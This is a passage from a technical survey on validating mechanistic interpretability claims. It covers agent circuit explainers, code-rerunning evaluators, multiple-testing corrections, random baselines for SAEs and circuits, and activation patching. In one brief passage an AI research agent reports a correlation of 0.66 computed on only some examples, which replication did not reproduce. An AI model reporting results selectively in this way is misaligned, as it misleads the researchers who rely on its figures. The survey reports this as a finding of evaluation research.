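The published groups scored higher than random ones in every case, which is some independent support for both the groups and the measure. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the published ones. But the published groups' scores are low, and for coloured objects they are close to zero. That could mean the published grouping is poor, or that exchanging weights is a poor test of shared function. Two heads with little effect on the output would look interchangeable whatever they did. Two heads in different layers could do the same job but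 need their input in different forms, so the test could miss what they share.

The test also measures only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them correctly and still explain all of them wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

### Agents on circuits they have not read about

Built-in circuits offer another way to avoid memorised answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components, and left out IOI because agents might remember it. The correct role of each component came from the program behind the model. The paper's agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes an explanation and tests it with an intervention. If the test fails, the agent can try again up to twice.

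Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. The agent had to assign each component to one of five categories, describe its role, and work out what the whole circuit did. They later tested three of the models on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. The circuit was published after the three models' reported training cut-offs.

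| Language model | Correct category | Description score (0–1) | Correct task | Code that ran | Correct roles in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

Always choosing the most common category would score 44%, so the category scores look better than they are. The descriptions were much less accurate. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed explanations that fitted their observations, but they had most of their trouble testing those explanations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but often planned tests that covered only part of its explanation.

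Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the most tasks on InterpBench but got seven of the ten roles in Llama wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer just because the component's output correlated with the answer. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that a good score on built-in circuits may not carry over to an ordinary model.

An agent can also get the right answer without studying the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model. It identified as many tasks as HyVE, about 77%, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed activations or attention, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

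### Running the code behind the claims

Instead of comparing conclusions, evaluators can check the work that led to them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation agent that reads a study's report, inspects its code and data, and reruns the experiments. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, a research agent had to replicate a published result. In another ten, the research agent had an open-ended goal with no known answer, such as finding circuits related to sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from human researchers.

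The evaluation agent used a checklist to assess whether the claims followed from the results, whether the experiments could be repeated, and whether the findings held for new data or models. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. A missing software package was enough to fail a check, and a project failed a check if any of three evaluation runs failed it, so these rates don't mean that most of the conclusions were false.

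Human reviewers, working separately with the same checklist, found 87 failures. The evaluation agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. It agreed with them on more than 80% of judgements, compared with about 45% on average for versions that couldn't run the code. The human reviews are a limited basis for comparison, since the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one reviewed each project.

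Rerunning a project can reveal choices that its report leaves out, though it can't show that the explanation is right. In one replication task, a research agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. Each time the evaluation agent repeated the work, the correlation differed from that value by more than 8%, and one replication gave 0.72. The research agent had calculated its figure on only some of the examples. Comparing only the circuits would not have revealed this, because the original and replicated circuits overlapped.

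## Random baselines and the risk of false discovery

A method that recovers most known circuits can still detect mechanisms where none exist. To estimate how often this happens, researchers use a *null baseline*: they run the same analysis where there is nothing of the claimed kind to find. Some null baselines require a new experiment, such as running the analysis on a network with random weights. For a search over thousands of latents, researchers can make a rough estimate with arithmetic alone.

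### Accidents in a large search

Suppose a researcher wants to find latents related to sarcasm. She collects 100 prompts, half of them sarcastic, and compares each latent's average value on the two halves. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one she observes if the latent has nothing to do with sarcasm. If she tests at the 5% level, she accepts a latent when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so each unrelated latent has a 1 in 20 chance of being accepted.

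That is tolerable for a single latent that she picked beforehand. But the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents each. If none of them has any relation to sarcasm, the expected number that pass is

$$0.05 \times 73{,}728 \approx 3{,}686.$$

Correlation between the latents doesn't change this average, but it makes the count less predictable, because similar latents tend to pass or fail together.

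Of the 3,686 latents, the researcher will probably study the one with the smallest p-value. Among 73,728 independent latents with no real effect, the smallest p-value will usually be around 0.00001. With 100 prompts, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the latent and the sarcasm label. When she reads the prompts on which this latent is most active, she will find a lot of sarcasm, because she selected the latent for its correlation with sarcasm. Calling it a sarcasm latent will then seem plausible, even though the correlation arose by chance.

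### Correcting for the number of tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 73,728 latents, the threshold becomes 0.05/73,728, or about 0.0000007. The chance that at least one unrelated latent passes can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 73,728 × 0.05/73,728 = 0.05. Weaker real effects also fail, because a latent now needs a difference of about five standard errors, compared with about two for a single test.

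The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of accidents among the accepted results. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ latents, where $q$ is the false discovery rate she is willing to tolerate. Take ten latents with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and five more above 0.1. For $q = 0.05$, the first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is below its threshold and no later one is, so she accepts four latents. Bonferroni would accept two, and uncorrected tests would accept five.

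For example, if 500 of the 73,728 latents pass, the weakest of them must have a p-value of at most 500 × 0.05/73,728, or about 0.00034. About 25 unrelated latents, or 5% of the 500, would pass that threshold by chance. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. If no latent has a real effect, every discovery is false, and the procedure accepts any latents in at most 5% of searches.

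In both corrections, $m$ must count every latent the researcher searched. Suppose she picks the ten latents with the strongest association on her 100 prompts and then tests those ten on the same prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, which sets the threshold at 0.005. The tenth-smallest of 73,728 p-values will be around 0.00014 even if every latent is unrelated to sarcasm, so all ten will pass. Correcting for only ten tests is valid only if she chose the ten latents without looking at the data she tests them on.

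She can fix this by choosing the latents on one set of prompts, testing them on another, and correcting for the ten tests in the second set. Or she can keep the original prompts and correct for the whole search. Neuroscientists made the same mistake with brain scans. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts how non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

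Formal corrections are still unusual in work on SAEs. One attempt comes from Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, a paper that uses *knockoffs*. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that preserves its correlations with the other latents but has no connection of its own with the label. Enkhbayar trained one classifier on the real latents and the copies together and compared the size of their coefficients:

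$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

If latent $j$ is irrelevant, its copy is as likely as the original to get the larger coefficient. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have $W_j \ge t$ by chance. The method sets $t$ so that this estimate stays below the chosen share $q$ of the accepted latents.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Preselecting latents by activity is harmless because activity doesn't depend on the labels. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 latents, of which no more than about 13 should be false discoveries on average. That guarantee assumes the copies closely resemble the real latents. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, which fits many SAE latents badly because they are exactly zero on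 most inputs.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal, which doesn't follow, because a real but weak association can easily fail such a test. An accepted latent has only been shown to help predict the label. The procedure doesn't test whether Pythia uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Corrections for multiple tests deal with chance, but they don't help when an association is real and comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. A latent that detects the word "papers" will also be active on new texts about papers, however carefully a researcher tests it. To find out whether training contributed to the association, she needs to compare the model with an untrained one.

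Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs in the normal way on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn so that each matrix kept its original mean and variance;
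- the same kind of random model, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They then scored 100 latents from each SAE automatically. A language model read texts that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of the latent. It then received texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the marks showed where the latent was active. Researchers call the resulting score *auto-interpretability*.

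In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did relatively badly. Reconstruction measures showed much the same pattern, with the random versions generally closer to the trained model than to the control. So a high auto-interpretability score on a large model is poor evidence that its SAE found something the model had learned.

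A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and its layers don't destroy that regularity. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent was active on the word "papers". In a version with random layers and trained embeddings, a latent in layer 24 was active on the token "tasks", and the automated explanation described it as nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. Such an explanation predicts the latent's activity well and seems to describe a concept, even though the latent only responds to one token.

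Heap and colleagues could tell the models apart by measuring how many different tokens each latent responded to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, this measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, where latents with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Those latents are better evidence of learned structure, although entropy is at best a rough measure of abstraction.

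There are two possible reasons why SAEs find so much in random layers. First, language may have a sparse structure that random layers preserve. If an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of the same few features in new directions. Second, random layers may make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both in toy experiments but did not determine which matters more in transformers.

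Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't mean that SAEs fail to learn anything from trained models. They cite earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones. A random transformer is a baseline for the claim that training created a feature, but not for the claim that activations contain information about the input, because a random transformer's activations also contain plenty of it.

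### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In a second kind of baseline, the language model is fully trained and the SAE isn't. Besides their tests with planted features, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each restricted version keeps either the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, or the decoder at or near its random starting point:

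- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The encoder learns freely, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder directions stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

Korznikov and colleagues report that a fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, against 0.87 for a baseline. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing. If the usual metrics measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, the trained SAE should have scored much higher than the baseline.

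The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a latent, given the latent's description. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for a concept such as positive sentiment. Chance is 0.5 for both. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as which language people speak there. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

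These headline comparisons don't all use the same baseline. The 0.69 for probing belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing to the soft-frozen one. The fuller results for one SAE type, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

| Version | What training could change | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
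| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and decoder directions within the limit | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Decoder and thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with baselines 30 times on each metric, across models, layers and SAE types, with three training runs per version. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. If there were no difference, about one or two in 30 would reach significance by chance. Training the whole SAE therefore improves these scores, though often only slightly. In the remaining comparisons, three runs are too few to show that the versions are equally good.

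The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the start. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so almost any feature is nearly at right angles to a random start. A latent could therefore learn to reach a cosine of up to about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. This doesn't explain most of the result, however, because the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to the start from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the possible cosine with a feature from 0.6 to about 0.3.

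For probing, the size of the SAE offers a simpler explanation. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some random ones will line up with a concept by accident. The sarcasm search had the same problem, but here testing the classifier on new texts exposes latents that fitted only the original sample. It doesn't rule out a random direction that happens to correlate with sentiment, because that correlation will hold on new texts too.

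The editing score has a different weakness. An edit that changes nothing should still score about 0.5, because it fails completely on the target but preserves every other fact. In one run on Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Similar scores there are almost no evidence of whether the SAEs learned similar features, because hardly any edits seem to have worked. The near tie at layer 12 is more informative because both scores are well above 0.5.

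Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAE features are meaningless. If an almost random dictionary can get a similar score, the score isn't enough to show that a trained dictionary has learned real features. The trained dictionary may still contain real features that don't raise its score. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, and compare the SAE with them separately on each metric. They haven't tried the baselines on transcoders.

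### The dead salmon

In 2009, a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found some points in its brain that were significantly related to the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research has a worse form of the problem shown by the dead salmon fMRI study. They collect cases in which probes, SAEs, circuit searches and other methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the false result in the salmon study, but they argue that many interpretability questions have no single right answer that the data could determine.

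To make this precise, they treat an explanation as a simplified model that should correctly answer a chosen range of questions about the network, such as how the output would change if someone ablated a certain head. An explanation $e$ has the average error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q))\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn from $\mu$, the range of questions the researcher cares about. $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer for the network on the inputs being studied, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The problem is *identifiable* if only one explanation has the lowest possible error, not counting explanations that differ from it only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore.

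Wang and colleagues used their completeness test to guard against parallel routes, which make a problem unidentifiable. If researchers ask only whether a circuit can produce the answer by itself, two circuits with one route each will both have zero error, and testing more prompts will never distinguish them. They would also have to ask other questions, such as what happens after ablating one route. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state in advance their questions, the kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error, and to report all the explanations that fit about equally well.

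Their proposal for the salmon problem itself is much simpler. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it, and give each explanation a score $T$, for example the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The numerator of the p-value is one plus the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network must score higher than all 20 to pass at the 5% level. Twenty networks are too few to correct for several tests. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would require at least 239.

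Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the test on probes, with 20 random networks in each of three experiments. In the first, they predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For predicting parts of speech, probes on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

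In the third experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. This time, for the baseline, they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, which already contained some geographical information. The last layers of the trained model still did significantly better than the random ones. If they had randomised the embeddings as well, the trained model might have done better only because of the information in its embeddings. The claim a test can support therefore depends on which parts of the model are randomised.

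The sentiment result shows that "better than guessing" was the wrong comparison. It doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, because the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and a test with 20 random networks can miss a real difference. Méloux and colleagues call this kind of correction "a very low bar", and they didn't run the test on SAEs or circuits. A method passes if it scores better on the trained network than on random ones, but its explanation could still be wrong.

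### Comparing circuits with random circuits

The obvious random baseline for a circuit is another circuit in the same model. A faithfulness score is hard to judge without one, because nobody knows what score an arbitrary set of connections would get. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests to supply that context and applied them to six circuits: two built with Tracr, the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and Python documentation in small attention-only transformers.

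Three of the tests are strict and don't involve random circuits of a similar size:

- *Equivalence.* Circuit and model should each do better on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins between 40% and 60% of the time.
- *Independence.* After the researchers ablate the circuit, what remains of the model should know nothing about the task. The null hypothesis is that its scores across prompts are independent of the full model's scores.
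- *Minimality.* Every edge should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in score. Repeating this shows how much the removal of a useless edge usually changes. The null hypothesis for a real edge is that removing it changes the score more than 90% of those removals do. They use a Bonferroni correction because they test every edge.

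In all three, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the data don't reject it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Reported both as a pass and as a fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

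The Tracr circuits are correct by construction, so the fact that they passed suggests that the tests don't reject a perfect circuit. The circuits that failed the equivalence test failed by wide margins. The IOI circuit did better than the full model on 24% of prompts, and the induction circuit on 3%. In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

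Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit also passes when the sample is too small to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that would happen. The induction data consisted of only 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because there was too little data.

The more flexible tests do use random circuits. Shi and colleagues built these by drawing random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had a chosen number of edges. Because the paths are complete, these circuits are a fairer baseline than the random edges in Khadka's specificity check. Their scores form the *reference distribution*.

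A small example shows how the test works. Let the null hypothesis be that a proposed circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits. Draw 20 random circuits, and let $L$ be the number that are more faithful than the proposed one. Under the null hypothesis, each has a 90% chance of winning, so $L$ should be around 18. The probability of 15 or fewer is

$$P(L \le 15) = \sum_{j=0}^{15}\binom{20}{j}\,0.9^{\,j}\,0.1^{\,20-j} \approx 0.043.$$

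The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if a circuit loses to 15 or fewer of the 20. With 16 losses, the p-value would be 0.13, which is too high to reject it.

The conclusion is very weak because it rules out only that the circuit is worse than 90% of random ones. A circuit that performed worse than 15 of 20 random circuits would still give a significant result, although researchers would not accept it as an explanation.

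Shi and colleagues mention this null hypothesis when they introduce the method, but they ran a much stricter test, which required evidence that a circuit would beat more than 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit needed at least 96 wins to pass. Twenty random circuits would have been too few, because a circuit with exactly a 90% chance of winning each comparison would win all 20 about 12% of the time.

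By this test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The other two beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. A small circuit can beat one containing nearly the whole model because a single missing edge can make a circuit much less faithful. If a task depends on 20 particular edges and a random circuit contains each of them with a probability of 0.9, it will have all 20 only about 12% of the time. The result is good evidence that these circuits contain important edges, but it doesn't show that they contain few unnecessary ones or that anyone has correctly explained what the edges do.

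Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from ablating each circuit with that from ablating random circuits of the same size. Ablating any of the four published circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true of the Python documentation circuit. Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were zero. Comparisons with random circuits therefore depend on the ablation method, as much as faithfulness scores do.

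The random circuits in these tests were drawn without a search, but Wang and colleagues chose the IOI heads for their large effects, so their circuit should beat random ones even if the explanation is wrong. To account for the search, researchers would have to repeat it on randomised models and compare the best circuit from each, as Méloux and colleagues propose. That would take a lot of work for a circuit found by hand, but an automatic method could run the same search on every model.

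## What interventions establish

A result that beats a random baseline is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how the model produces its answer. To learn that, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. What they can conclude depends on what they changed and what they left alone.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model into three levels, using refusal as an example. At the first level, if a classifier can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. At the second, if changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations influence refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism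 or that the effect holds for new attempts to trick the model. The third level concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it answered, and a positive result applies only to that prompt.

### Necessary, sufficient or only influential

Activation patching can run in two directions, and a result in one does not imply the corresponding result in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the prompt that produces the behaviour *clean* and the comparison prompt *corrupted*. If copying a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run breaks the behaviour, the component was necessary to maintain it. If copying the activation from the clean run into the corrupted run brings the behaviour back, the component was sufficient to restore it. Ablation with zeros or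 averages is a version of the first experiment.

Redundant pathways can mislead a researcher who ablates one head at a time. Suppose that heads A and B each detect a repeated name, and that a later head C needs only one of the two signals. Each signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal, so the researcher will conclude that neither matters. The table compares this case with one in which C needs both signals.

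| Experiment | C's output if either signal is enough | C's output if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, ablate A or B | 1 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, ablate A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore A or B | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore A and B | 1 | 1 |

When two heads provide redundant pathways, either is sufficient to produce the behavior, so neither is necessary. If a later component needs signals from both heads, both are necessary and one alone is not enough. Patching activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests for sufficiency, so it is the better way to find redundant components, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains.

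The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a real example of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually compensate only partly, and cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 10 to the correct answer's logit would lower that logit by only 3. Researchers can't rule out redundancy by ablating every combination of heads, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

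"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron activates on the combination and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize". But that activation already reflects what the earlier layers computed on the clean prompt, so the neuron doesn't produce the answer by itself. Restoring only the head has no effect, because the second word is still random.

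Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of comparison prompt determines what it finds. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the clean prompt finds where it represents the language.

Steering gives weaker evidence about how a model normally works, because the experimenter often adds a direction at a strength the model would not reach by itself. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but the model may not need or use it on ordinary prompts. The "rabbit" injections in Claude's poems had this limit.

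The experiments are more convincing together than separately. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Faithfulness scores that favour the worse circuit

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, cites an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations it could actually have. Values from another prompt are realistic, but they may not fit what the circuit is computing on the current prompt. In every case, the circuit's components receive inputs they would not normally get.

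Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change *context distortion* and asked whether it can make a worse circuit look better. They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would naturally preserve more of the model's behaviour. Their faithfulness score for a circuit $S$ is

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

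Here $p_M$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each possible output, and $V$ is a set of 100 validation prompts. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more, so an $F$ closer to zero means a more faithful circuit.

The second measure, $Q$, is *held-out agreement*, or how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. For greater-than, $Q$ is instead how often the circuit completes the year with a valid number. Geng and colleagues always calculate $Q$ by replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts, whichever replacement they use for $F$.

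They call a pair *misranked* if circuit $B$ has the better agreement but circuit $W$ has the better faithfulness score:

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Suppose $B$ agrees with the model 95% of the time and $W$ 90%, but their faithfulness scores are −0.4 and −0.3. A researcher who picks the one with the higher $F$ will choose $W$, which agrees with the model five percentage points less often.

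Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. Ten tasks came from InterpBench, and earlier studies had published circuits for the other four: IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms. They then compared circuits found by the same method for the same task. The table covers the four tasks with published circuits. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to connections instead of components. "Loss" is the average difference in $Q$ within the misranked pairs.

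| Discovery method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Loss (points) | Misranked, zeros | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

When Geng and colleagues used values from other prompts, they found misrankings in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but the losses were small. They tested each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so for a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ depends on 300 comparisons, and a loss of one percentage point comes from only three of them. They also counted misrankings however small the difference, so some of these pairs might have changed order with different test prompts.

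Some disagreement would occur even without context distortion, because $F$ depends on all the probabilities and $Q$ only on the final answer. But changing the faithfulness measure doesn't solve the problem. Across the four methods, the misranking rate was 18.0% with $F$, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping some of a known circuit's components, from a single one up to 75%, for the same number from outside it. On the greater-than task, $F$ misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts but 53.4% when they were zeros, which is no better than chance. With zeros, the average loss in the misranked pairs was 25.5 points, too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts.

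Part of this contrast comes from the design, because $Q$ always uses values from other prompts and so should agree best with an $F$ that does the same. The result shows that the ranking depends heavily on the type of ablation, but zeros are not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, 33.9% of pairs were misranked with averages and only 3.9% with zeros.

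To test whether the replaced signals cause the wrong rankings, they selected 100 pairs that $F$ misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a difference of at least 0.5 points in $Q$. They left the circuits unchanged, restored some connections outside them to their values in the intact model, and calculated $F$ again. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of connections. A pair counted as reversed only if the same selection corrected its ranking on both sets of prompts. This happened for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

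This is direct evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings. But the search gets 50 attempts per pair, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking. The restored values may also supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed. Geng and colleagues therefore use restoration to diagnose the problem and don't propose it as a new faithfulness score.

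$Q$ doesn't identify the true mechanism either, because it is also measured under an intervention and a circuit can match the model's answers through different steps. On the Python documentation task, the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers, while the circuits from Edge-SP averaged 37%. That agreement alone can't show that the Edge-SP circuits are closer to how the model computes its answers. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only that faithfulness scores can favour circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour less well.

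### Patching a direction that the model may not use

Patching a whole head or layer replaces everything it carries. To test a single feature, researchers can patch one direction in the activation and leave the rest unchanged. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output in exactly the intended way even when the model doesn't normally use $v$. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input:

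$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x,\,0,\,x) \;\mapsto\; y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third hidden unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit also contains $x$, but the output does not depend on that unit, so Makelov and colleagues call it *disconnected*. The second unit would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it *dormant*.

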